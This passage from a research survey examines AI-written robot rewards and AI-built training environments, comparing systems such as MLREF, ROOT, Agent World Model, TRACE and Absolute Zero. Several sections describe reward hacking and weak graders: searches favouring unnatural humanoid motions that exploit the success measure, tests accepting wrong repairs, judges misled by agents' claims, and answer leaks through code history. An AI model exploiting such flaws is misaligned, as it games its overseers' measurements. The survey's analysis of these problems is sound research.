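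MLREF, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), breaks rewards into named modules, each of which covers one aspect of the task. A reward is a weighted sum,

R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K,

and the language model can add, delete or rewrite single modules. The weights combine the language model's opinion of each module with a measured correlation between that module's value and the robot's success during training. If a round makes things worse, the system goes back to the earlier set of modules. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the author model, MLREF ran three searches of nine rounds with three candidates each, or 81 training runs per task.

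Both papers report large gains on the Isaac tasks, but much of the gain comes from one task, opening a cabinet door. Controllers trained on the human-written reward open the door 11% of the time, and those trained on F alone open it 4% of the time. The normalized score is divided by the difference between these rates, 0.07, so a controller that nearly always opens the door scores almost 14. Ma and colleagues capped their scores, but the scores in these two papers appear to be uncapped. The last column below shows the averages without the cabinet task, recalculated from the published results.

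| Experiment | System | Author model | Mean of 7 tasks | Mean without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-Agent | Eureka | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent | RF-Agent | GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| RF-Agent | Eureka | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | RF-Agent | GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| MLREF | Eureka | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| MLREF | RF-Agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.63 | 1.49 |
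| MLREF | MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.29 | 1.56 |

RF-Agent still leads Eureka in the RF-Agent paper's own experiment, but by a smaller margin. MLREF's reported improvement of 25.2% over the best earlier system disappears, and Eureka does slightly better than MLREF. MLREF did improve on the cabinet task, opening the cabinet 99.7% of the time, against 70.1% for RF-Agent and 39.7% for Eureka. On the ten two-handed tasks, MLREF had the highest average success rate, 70.8% against 66.4% for Eureka, but it was the best system on only two of them.

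The MLREF rows are weaker evidence of how the systems compare with people, because Liu and colleagues reused the human scores from the RF-Agent experiment instead of training on the human rewards again. Even Eureka's ant ran about twice as fast in their set-up as in the RF-Agent experiment, and longer training may explain some of that difference.

One task also dominates the average of a newer system. *R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one prompt to invent unusual rewards, another to make cautious repairs and a third to combine good rewards. With Qwen3-Max writing the rewards, it averaged 2.49 on six Isaac tasks, against 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. The cabinet task contributed more than half of R²E's total. Without that task, the averages are about 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13, so the AI-written rewards still beat the human ones on average, but by much less than the six-task averages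 suggest.

### ROOT and behavior that is hard to measure

It is easy to write a formula that measures how fast a robot dog moves, but harder to write one for whether it is trotting. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog that earns a high reward for forward motion even though it pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. The system, also called ROOT, takes a description of the movement in ordinary language and does not use a numerical measure of success to choose among rewards.

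In ROOT, Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of each trained controller and describes how the movement differs from the request. ROOT stores this description with the reward code and training statistics in a tree of past experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then proposes a change, criticizes it in light of earlier attempts, and decides which stored reward to revise and how, taking a separate role for each step.

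Sadikoglu and colleagues compared ROOT with Eureka, Text2Reward and three other systems on seven tasks, with the same language model writing the rewards in every system. Three other AI models rated, from 1 to 5, how well each movement matched the request. ROOT averaged 4.14, and the best of the other systems averaged 3.56. ROOT scored 86.8% and Eureka 79.6% on a separate measure computed from the simulator. For a trot, this measure depends partly on the timing of the footsteps.

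ROOT did not do best on every task. For a sideways crab-like crawl, Text2Reward matched the required footstep pattern 65% of the time and ROOT 48%. Human judges preferred ROOT's movements to other systems' in 51 to 63% of comparisons, depending on the task, and 51% is barely above chance. The AI models that rated the movements were also unreliable. They gave another system's trot 3.94 out of 5, although it scored 0% on the simulator's measure.

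One of ROOT's controllers also worked on a real robot dog. Over seven or eight trials, it trotted with a steadier rhythm than either the manufacturer's controller or one trained on a hand-written reward, though the manufacturer's controller came closer to the ideal timing between diagonal legs. ROOT still trains a new controller for every reward it tests, using 20 million to about 98 million simulated steps each time. In a comparison on two tasks, it used less training compute than Eureka but made more calls to language models.

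### Skill at reward design or search

These results could mean that language models understand how to design rewards. They could also mean that a model that writes plausible code will eventually produce a good reward if the best of a few hundred attempts is selected using a success measure the model didn't write. The two explanations lead to different predictions about single attempts, weaker reward-writing models and searches without a success measure.

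Single attempts are usually not good enough. Eureka's first-round rewards did worse on average than human-written ones, even though the software had already picked the best of 16. Attempts can also vary widely. In an example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, a language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and all eight passed the initial checks. One produced a controller that succeeded 89% of the time, and another produced one that never succeeded. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) also found that rewards written in one pass did worse than those from a search, especially for fast-moving and lengthy tasks. But when the language model had guidance from a separate system about cause and effect in the task, a single pass did about as well as the best searches, which suggests that better information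 can replace a lot of trial and error.

The revisions mostly look like search too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gave six published systems equal numbers of training runs and found that most performed about equally well. Later rounds of revision helped less and less. The researchers think this is because most rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. They also tested 30 design choices, many of which had seemed promising to the people who proposed them, and only four clearly helped. These were simple changes, such as keeping the controller from the point in training where its reward was highest, or showing the language model the last four rounds instead of just one.

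The choice of model that writes the rewards affects the results, so search alone doesn't explain them. Eureka did worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4, though it still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most Isaac tasks. In the RF-Agent experiment, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o raised Eureka from below the human level to above it, whether or not the cabinet task is counted. In MLREF, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o cut average performance on three tasks to 40.9% of the full system's. On one of these, unscrewing a bottle cap, success fell from 98.7% to 4.1%. Removing any other single part of MLREF reduced average performance by less.

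More search can partly make up for a weaker reward-writing model. Excluding the cabinet task, RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini scored about the same as Eureka with GPT-4o. Gao and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to write rewards for the bottle cap task that worked at least about as well as the human-written one, but they used 512 training runs, compared with 81 for MLREF. The experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

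Better models could write better rewards partly because they have memorized more published ones. To test this, Gao and colleagues invented two tasks for the ant: lying on its back with its feet in the air, and running to a checkpoint and back. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent scored 0.73 and 0.82 out of 1, while training directly on the success measure gave 0.12 and 0.05. The model evidently did not need a reward for the same task in its training data, though the data surely included rewards for similar tasks.

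Searches without a numerical success measure are the hardest test of the second explanation. Ma and colleagues tried one in which a person judged success instead, watching a humanoid run and describing in everyday language what to change. The resulting controller ran slightly slower than Eureka's best, but most of 20 outside judges preferred it. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on rewards for a racing game, also does without a success measure during the search, because defining one can be as hard as writing the reward. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the language model writes its own measures of performance from the task description.

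*RDA* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5 uses images of the robot's movements to work out what went wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* adds five simple changes to that system and calls the result ERA-U. ERA-U chooses rewards by a vision model's rating of the robot's movements, without access to the benchmark's score. Across 21 tasks, it still ranked above all but one of the published systems that use the score. The researchers had used benchmark scores on four of the tasks to choose the changes, but the ranking held when they left those tasks out. An otherwise identical version that chose rewards by the benchmark's score ranked first, so a success measure written by people still helped.

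Visual feedback has limits. When two of the researchers judged from video whether the robots had completed their tasks, their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark's scores for a robot arm handling objects (0.78), but weakly for robots that assist patients (0.36) and for humanoids (0.26). Video also doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing. One controller scored well at scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pushed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

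In ROOT, removing the records of past experiments reduced average accuracy on three gaits from 51% to 11%, and removing the video feedback as well reduced it to 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rewards in all three versions, so its knowledge of how a dog canters or a crab walks was almost useless without evidence of what its earlier rewards had done.

Language models seem to contribute more than random guessing but less than an expert's understanding. They pick out relevant quantities, write code that runs and sometimes make sensible use of training statistics, which makes the search far more efficient than trying formulas at random. They cannot reliably predict which reward will work, but a good measure of success makes up for this. That measure can be a formula or another model that can detect whether the robot succeeded. For the inability argument, this means that a model can write rewards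 that outperform an expert's without having an expert's understanding, if training runs are cheap and success is easy to recognize.

The search also exploits mistakes in the benchmark's success measure. On two humanoid tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 controllers earned at least 75% of the maximum score, and the raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers then programmed one humanoid to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both scored about as well as those nine. Greater skill at writing rewards would not fix this as long as the search chooses whatever scores highest on the success measure.

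### Who did the five jobs

| Job | Eureka, RF-Agent and MLREF | ROOT |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the skill to train | People, mostly by using existing benchmarks | People, by describing a movement |
| Building tasks and environments | People | People |
| Writing the grader or reward | People wrote the success measure and the language model wrote the reward | The language model wrote the reward and a video model judged success |
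| Checking quality | Software, by running the code and applying the success measure | Language and video models |
| Running training and deciding what to scale up | Software ran it, within a budget that people set | Software ran it, within a budget that people set |

The author model took over part of one job in Eureka and more of the checking in ROOT, and newer agents can do even more. For a comparison in *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built the training environment and the success measure, then searched for a reward in two rounds of two candidates. It also compared the candidates and decided how to revise them, whereas Eureka used a fixed rule. People still chose the tasks and set the budget. If such an agent misunderstands a task, the same mistake can enter both the reward and the test of whether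 the reward worked.

None of these systems produces a language model that is better at writing rewards. They train a controller, which turns sensor readings into motor commands and cannot read a task description or write code. Eureka's 11,600 training runs did not change GPT-4. Its rewards improved from round to round only because its prompt contained the previous round's results, and a new search started from nothing. No improved model goes on to write the next set of rewards, so there is no second generation in which the gains could grow or shrink. Improving the reward writer itself would require using the training signal to train a language model.

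## Experiments in which language models build training environments for other models

Language models also write training environments for other language models. Unlike a robot controller, the model being trained could in principle write the next set of tasks.

### How a pipeline makes one coding task

Suppose a developer wants to turn a working calendar program into a training task. A typical pipeline goes as follows:

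1. An agent installs the program in a container, a sealed-off system that starts in the same state every time, and runs its tests. All thirty-one pass.
2. A language model edits the code to create a problem, for example by giving every February 28 days.
3. The program's own tests serve as the grader. If they don't cover the edited code, a model can write new ones.
4. Software runs the tests again. At least one must now fail, and must pass once the original code is back. Otherwise the software discards the task.
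5. A model reads the edit, a failing test and its error message, and writes a bug report like one from a user, without giving away the answer.
6. The trainee attempts the task several times, and the developer drops it if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

*SWE-smith* (2025), which later systems often use as a baseline, works similarly. It produced 50,000 tasks from 128 Python codebases, according to *SERA* (2026), a paper on training programming agents. It uses tests that the programmers had already written rather than writing hidden ones. Those tests reflect people's knowledge of what the program should do, so the author model only has to break working code in a way that a test detects.

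In the closest successor, *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a general-purpose model asked to create bugs keeps producing familiar kinds. They reversed 13,407 real repairs from 688 codebases, so that each became an example of correct code turning into faulty code, and trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on these examples. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the small model describes the bug in words and another model edits the code. The small model learned from descriptions written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

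Four other language models then tried to solve the tasks. The averages below come from the published results for each solver.

| Author | Method | Average pass rate of four solvers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-smith's rewriting prompt | 49% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SWE-smith's rewriting prompt | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-smith's rewriting prompt | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on reversed repairs | SWE-at-Scale | 42% |
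| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on bug descriptions | SWE-at-Scale+ | 31% |
| Human experts | DeepSWE, a hard benchmark | 50% |

After training, the small author model wrote harder tasks than the larger models did. It produced a usable task for 73% of the codebases within five tries, or 94% in the second version, compared with 72% for the best version of the rewriting prompt. People still had to discard trivial edits. These results don't show how much a trainee would learn from the tasks, and a low pass rate can mean that a task is faulty rather than hard.

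Reinforcement learning can also improve the model that writes the environments. When Wolf and colleagues trained their bug-writing model with it, the share of its bugs that were valid rose from 32% to 79% in 30 training steps. On codebases set aside for evaluation, the median usable bug broke five tests after training, up from two.

Other successors start from real problems. *SWE-Universe* (2026) argues that planted bugs miss much of the complexity of real ones, and has an agent write graders for problems from public codebases. The pipeline in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) starts with 6 million pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), and a judging model selects 1 million of them. Agents then build the containers and write the instructions. Where the programmers left no suitable tests, the agents write those too, so they have to work out what correct behavior is. *SWE-Hub*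 (2026) points out that most such pipelines still produce a single kind of task, often a short repair.

### Agent World Model and applications written from scratch

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used no existing codebases. Their system, Agent World Model, had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 1,000 small applications, such as online shops and travel services. The researchers supplied 100 popular domain names as a starting point. For each application, GPT-5 wrote:

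- ten requests that a user might make
- a database, with the records needed to make those requests possible
- the tools that an agent would use to read and change the database
- checks that compare the database before and after an attempt

If code crashed, the software sent GPT-5 the error message and prompted it to correct the code, up to five times. The average application had about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools. The published costs are about $57 per 100 samples, so the whole collection probably cost roughly $600 in model fees.

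Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters were trained with GRPO on 526 of the applications. An attempt earned 1 point for completing the request and 0.1 for completing part of it. A badly formatted tool call ended the attempt and subtracted a point.

Wang and colleagues tested the models they trained on three outside benchmarks: BFCLv3, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly; τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online tools. They compared these models with the original models and with models trained in two other ways. One method had GPT-5 make up each tool's response instead of running code. The other used EnvScaler, a set of 191 AI-written environments based on existing tasks.

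| Benchmark | Trainee | Before training | GPT-5 as simulator | EnvScaler | Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.1 | 64.5 |
| BFCLv3 | 8B | 53.8 | 52.5 | 36.8 | 65.9 |
| BFCLv3 | 14B | 61.3 | 67.7 | – | 70.2 |
| τ²-Bench | 4B | 15.8 | 13.7 | 29.0 | 22.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 8B | 26.4 | 31.3 | 39.4 | 33.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 14B | 36.7 | 31.4 | – | 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
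| MCP-Universe | 8B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| MCP-Universe | 14B | 8.4 | 10.6 | – | 12.3 |

Training in Agent World Model's environments improved every model's scores on all three benchmarks, even though its tasks were designed without using any of them. EnvScaler did better than Agent World Model on τ²-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because EnvScaler's starting tasks may overlap with that benchmark.

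Most of the improvement was on easy problems. On BFCLv3, the 8B trainee gained 26.7 points on problems needing the fewest function calls and 1.1 points on those needing the most. The penalty for badly formatted calls may explain part of this, since a trainee that learns to format calls properly would improve most on problems that need only one correct call.

The number of environments also mattered. Training the 4B model on only 10 applications made it much worse, probably because it adapted too closely to them. Training on 100 gave large gains, and 526 gave more. The ability of language models to generate many environments is therefore useful in itself, since few research groups could write hundreds of applications by hand.

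### ClawEnvKit and the price of an environment

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) made environments at an even lower cost, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce 1,040 of them for $80 in model fees, or about 8 cents each. The cost is low partly because most tasks use a shared library of mock services, such as an imitation of Gmail, so the system doesn't have to write a new application every time.

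The system has three parts. A parser takes a request like "ten email tasks of medium difficulty" and lists the actions, objects and constraints it involves. A generator writes the instructions, the starting data and the scoring rules. A validator then checks that the files are complete, that everything on the parser's list appears in the task, and that the task is possible. For instance, it should reject a task that asks for tomorrow's emails. If a task fails these checks, the system tries again up to three times.

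In the main experiments, the researchers used the environments to test existing models, not to train one, so there is no gain to compare with the $80. They do propose using the system for training, with tasks that adapt to an agent's weaknesses.

The researchers compared the generated environments with Claw-Eval, a set of 104 human-written tasks that they estimate took about two hours each to write. An AI judge rated the generated tasks slightly higher for clarity (3.54 against 3.38) and for how well the instructions, tools and scoring fitted together (0.59 against 0.51). All the generated tasks passed the system's own validator because it had already removed those that didn't.

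The models' scores give more reason for doubt. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 54.9, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.4. GPT-5-nano came out ahead partly because it broke fewer of the safety rules, but it also completed almost as much of the work, 48.9% compared with 49.7% for Opus. If tasks barely distinguish a weak model from a strong one, training on them may not reward the abilities a developer cares about.

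### TRACE and environments aimed at a trainee's weaknesses

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for skills a particular trainee lacks, then builds an environment for each one. Agent World Model and ClawEnvKit produce tasks without this first step.

First, the trainee attempts a set of tasks. An analysis agent reads the transcripts, lists skills that the tasks seem to need, and marks which ones each attempt used. TRACE keeps a skill if at least 10% of failed attempts lacked it and the share lacking it was at least 20 percentage points higher among failures than among successes. In customer service, one such skill was finishing a request with several parts. A customer might ask to cancel two reservations and change a third, and the trainee would cancel the first and then say goodbye.

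A second agent writes a program that generates practice tasks for that skill, with new customers and records each time. In one of these environments, the trainee earns 1 point for changing the database correctly and giving the customer the right information, but 0.3 if only the database change is correct. TRACE trains a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, on each environment. It then trains a router that chooses among the adapters as the model works.

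Kang and colleagues tested two trainees, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, against several alternatives with matched training budgets.

| Training method | τ²-Bench, Qwen3-30B | τ²-Bench, Qwen3.6-27B | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-30B | SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 50.0% | 26.0% | 68.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own environment | 37.8% | 53.7% | – | – |
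| Agent World Model | 38.4% | – | – | – |
| SWE-RL, a method for programming agents | – | – | 32.6% | 70.4% |
| TRACE, one skill | 40.3% | 55.4% | 36.6% | 71.0% |
| TRACE, all skills | 48.2% | 59.1% | 41.0% | 73.2% |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For this benchmark, TRACE used only separate SWE-smith tasks, both to find weaknesses and to train, so the weaker trainee's 15-point gain is a held-out result. The τ²-Bench gain is less clearly held-out, because the agent diagnosed weaknesses from attempts in that benchmark's environment. On ToolSandBox, a different test of tool use, the τ²-Bench trainee's average score rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but the number of scenarios it completed perfectly rose only from 19 to 20 out of 129.

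The τ²-Bench results allow a rough estimate of the capability multiplier M. Training in the human-built environment added 4.9 points to the weaker model and TRACE added 15.3, a ratio of about 3. But much of TRACE's gain came from the adapters and router, which people designed. A single adapter trained on all the AI-written environments together added 8.0 points, a ratio of about 1.6. Even this ratio is uncertain, because the matched budgets cover training but apparently not the compute that the analysis and writing agents used.

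People also gave the writing agent a good deal of expertise. They instructed it to award partial credit, to aim for scenarios that the trainee completes about 30 to 60% of the time, and to check the rewards over at least 100 attempts. More than 60% of groups of attempts should have mixed scores. The agent can follow these instructions without understanding why a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical scores.

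### Rubrics written by language models

Code can check whether an order was cancelled, but not whether a reply was polite or a summary was useful. For tasks like these, the author model can write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain, and a judging model scores each attempt against it.

ClawEnvKit combines the two methods. Its rubric judge determines at most 55% of the task-completion score, or 44% of the total score. Most of the other checks use server records, so an agent gets no credit for claiming to have sent an email it never sent.

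Wang and colleagues measured how the choice of grader affects training. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 writes code that extracts the relevant changes from the database, along with criteria for interpreting them. GPT-5 then gives a verdict based on this evidence and the transcript. They compared this grader with a judge given only the transcript and with code that produced the verdict on its own.

| Grader used in training | BFCLv3, 4B | BFCLv3, 8B | BFCLv3, 14B |
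|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the transcript | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 |
| Code alone | 55.7 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| Judge with evidence from code | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 |

The combined grader was clearly the best. Training with the transcript judge even made the 4B model worse. A judge can be misled by an agent's account of its actions, while code can mark a good attempt wrong because the application timed out or contained a bug. The combined grader accounts for both problems.

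The judge's strength also matters. When three models each graded 100 attempts five times, GPT-5.1 was consistent on 91% of them and the open model Qwen3.5-122B on 76%. A judge that changes its verdict adds noise to the training signal. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge can repeat the same mistake.

### How many tasks are faulty

Language models make many mistakes when they write whole environments. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examined 500 unfiltered, AI-written web environments and found an average of 12.4 defects in each. Most defects involved the meaning or structure of the environment. Defects that made a task infeasible were less common but the most likely to stop an agent from finishing.

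Two AI reviewers checked a sample of 100 applications from Agent World Model, and one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most of the bugs affected only a few tools or unusual inputs. The reviewers judged that 12 to 14% of tasks were impossible to complete, compared with 47 to 57% for EnvScaler. Agent World Model also reports that the models being trained never solved 24 to 28% of the training tasks, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the tasks are challenging. If the reviewers were right, impossible tasks could make up as much as half of these unsolved tasks.

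The most careful audit is in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which covers SWE-Gym, a collection of about 2,400 training tasks taken from GitHub. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined what each test required. If a requirement looked unfair, the models wrote a different repair that followed the bug report and ran the tests on it. The results show how many bad graders get through the check that most pipelines rely on, which is that the tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference repair. They don't measure the mistakes of AI authors, because people wrote these bug reports and tests.

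Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a correct repair. In one, the test called a private function whose name wasn't in the bug report, so a model in training could pass only by guessing the name. Such tasks are easy to mistake for hard ones. In a sample that the researchers later used for training, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved had this fault, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. On one task, adding a sentence to the bug report raised successes from zero to seven out of eight.

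Tests also accepted wrong repairs. Even after the audit removed or corrected the unfair tasks, at least 26% of the distinct repairs that passed were wrong because they broke something no test covered. Planted bugs may cause fewer unfair rejections, since the tests then check behavior the program already had, but a repair can still pass those tests and break something else.

The auditing models tried to repair 588 tasks by adding the missing requirement to the bug report, but only 184 passed a second audit. In the end, 1,087 of the 2,265 tasks remained.

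Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on either original or audited tasks, using sets of equal size and difficulty, with three runs for each. The copies trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common filter that takes far fewer resources, gave no such gain because GRPO already learns almost nothing from those tasks. The harm comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes passes, which made up about a fifth of the groups of attempts that affected its weights.

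Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong repairs did not detectably change the trained model's final scores. A training signal can therefore contain many errors and still be useful, at least in a run this short.

Environments can also leak answers, for example when the codebase's later history contains the real fix. The pipeline in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* removes this history as soon as a container starts. This prevents one kind of leak, but doesn't show how often agents would have used it.

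In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) write that methods for checking whether environments are correct are well established, but that researchers have paid much less attention to the environments' diversity, complexity and realism. The SWE-Gym audit suggests that even the standard check for correctness misses a lot.

### Whether the author has to be stronger than the trainee

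Some of these gains may come from distillation. In Agent World Model, GPT-5 wrote the tasks and graded the attempts of the Qwen3 trainees, which were far weaker models. However, the trainees did not copy GPT-5's answers. Training with GPT-5 as a simulator, on the same tasks and with the same tools, also gave them access to its knowledge but helped much less. Exposure to a stronger model is therefore not enough to explain the result, though GPT-5's judgement may still have contributed.

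The TRACE paper doesn't name the model that built the training environments. The project's code page, ScalingIntelligence's *TRACE*, has instructions for users to give to a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, so that model was probably stronger than the weaker trainee. The better trainee scored 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified after training, slightly above GPT-5.2-Codex's public score, but it's unknown whether it surpassed the model that built its environments.

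Wang and colleagues did vary the author. They ran their pipeline with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-122B, and compared the resulting applications.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code that ran successfully | 87% | 99% | 77% |
| Applications with bugs | 83% | 89% | 100% |
| Bugs per application | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Feasibility of tasks, from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

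The open model was worse at writing applications but still usable, and its applications were just as varied. The comparison measured only the applications. It did not include a swap test, which would have shown whether the differences affect a model trained on them.

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same model to modify the training environments and to learn from them, to rule out distillation from a stronger model. Based on the learner's attempts, the model adds a layer of code to an existing environment rather than writing tasks from scratch, and the original human-built grader stays in place. For example, if the learner submits repairs without testing them, the added code can reject any submission until the learner has run the tests.

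In the main experiments, the learner wrote short notes about what it had learned from practice and used them on new problems, with no change to its weights. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 47.7% of the problems without notes, 49.9% with notes from the original environments, 50.1% with notes from SWE-smith tasks and 52.6% with notes from the modified environments. The 52.6% figure varied by 2.7 points between runs, so the advantage of the modified environments is uncertain from this model's results alone. But notes from the modified environments also did 3.2 to 3.7 points better than notes from the originals for three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already solved 67% without notes.

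A smaller experiment changed the model's weights, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Training in the modified environments instead of the originals raised success from 81.4% to 87.9% on familiar kinds of chores and from 66.0% to 67.4% in the shop, but lowered it from 89.6% to 88.8% on unfamiliar chores. Huang and colleagues state the same-model rule only for the experiments with notes, so this result is weaker evidence against distillation.

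An author only as capable as the learner can therefore help, though by less than the 15 points that TRACE reported. Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate reached 54.8% as the number of modified environments rose to 300, but each round added less than the one before. By the third round, the learner solved about a third of the practice tasks every time, and the author couldn't make them harder without making them impossible. The author's ability stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether a better author would have sustained the gains.

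There is less evidence that weaker models can write good training environments. The 9-billion-parameter model in SWE-at-Scale wrote tasks that larger models often failed, but it had thousands of human repairs to learn from and existing tests to grade the results. Finding the unfair tests in SWE-Gym took two of the strongest models available, although the data was for training a model with 9 billion parameters. Breaking a program seems to take much less skill than judging whether its tests are fair.

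### Who built, graded and chose

| Job | SWE-smith and SWE-at-Scale | Agent World Model | ClawEnvKit | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the skill to train | People | People chose tool use, and GPT-5 proposed the scenarios | People, through a written request | People chose the benchmark, and an agent found the weaknesses |
| Building tasks and environments | Models, using codebases that people wrote | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, using mostly ready-made services | A coding agent |
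| Writing the grader or reward | People wrote the tests | GPT-5 wrote the checks and judged the attempts | Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 15 types of check that people designed | A coding agent, following rules that people wrote |
| Checking quality | Software ran the tests, and in SWE-at-Scale people rejected trivial edits | Software caught crashes, and GPT-5 corrected the code | Software and a language model | A coding agent, using targets that people set |
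| Running training and deciding what to scale up | People | People | No training in the main experiments | People, using a fixed procedure |

The models in these systems did most of the building and much of the grading. In TRACE, an agent also helped choose which skills to train, which is part of setting the direction of research. The method was fairly mechanical. The agent compared successful and failed transcripts for about five minutes per pass, and a fixed rule selected the skills. In ten repetitions of the customer service analysis, the agent found the same three main weaknesses every time. An agent can apparently work out what a model should practice next without much research judgement, as long as people have already decided which tasks the model should be good at.

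## Experiments in which a model writes its own training tasks

A model that trains on tasks it wrote itself cannot be learning by distillation from a stronger task author. It can still get outside information from sources such as a programming language, code that people wrote, or a grader someone else trained.

### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model both write and solve small programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. If the program adds up the digits of a number, for example, the input 352 gives 10. The model can make three kinds of puzzle from this:

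- predict the output, given the program and 352
- find an input that gives 10, where 91 is as good an answer as 352
- write the program, given a short description and some inputs with their outputs

Training repeats these steps:

1. The model reads a few of its earlier puzzles and writes a new program and input.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program twice. Software discards the puzzle if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output is the correct answer.
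3. The model attempts the puzzle several times.
4. Python checks each attempt. It runs the program on a proposed input, or tests a proposed program on examples that the model has not seen.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on both its puzzle-writing and its solving.

The model receives a reward of 1 − s for writing a puzzle, where s is its pass rate on that puzzle, except that the reward is 0 when s is 0. A puzzle it solves a quarter of the time therefore earns 0.75. Python computes the answer, so the model does not have to supply it.

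Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which they used in training.

| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
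| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The larger Coder models gained more than the smaller ones. On puzzles like those in training, the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the 3B model had levelled off.

In the paper's main comparison, the 7B Coder model beat the best model trained on human-selected problems by 1.8 points, but the two models had different starting points. Starting from plain Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero added 7.0 points and 57,000 human-selected mathematics problems added 8.8. Starting from the Coder version, Absolute Zero added 10.2 points and the best human-selected set added 4.1. The ratios of these gains give rough estimates of 0.8 and 2.5 for the capability multiplier M, though the training budgets were not matched.

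### Self-Challenging Agents

In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) had the model write its own grader, because a Python interpreter can determine what a program returns but not whether an agent has booked the right flight. Llama-3.1-8B first explored a set of tools, then wrote an instruction, code to check the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. Software kept the task only if the checking code accepted the solution and rejected all three failures.

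The same model attempted 800 of these tasks and trained on its successful attempts. Its average success rate on separate, human-made tests rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. An earlier method without such checks reached 12.9%. Web browsing, one of the four test settings, accounted for more than 60% of the gain. Success at airline bookings rose from 2.5% to 4.2%.

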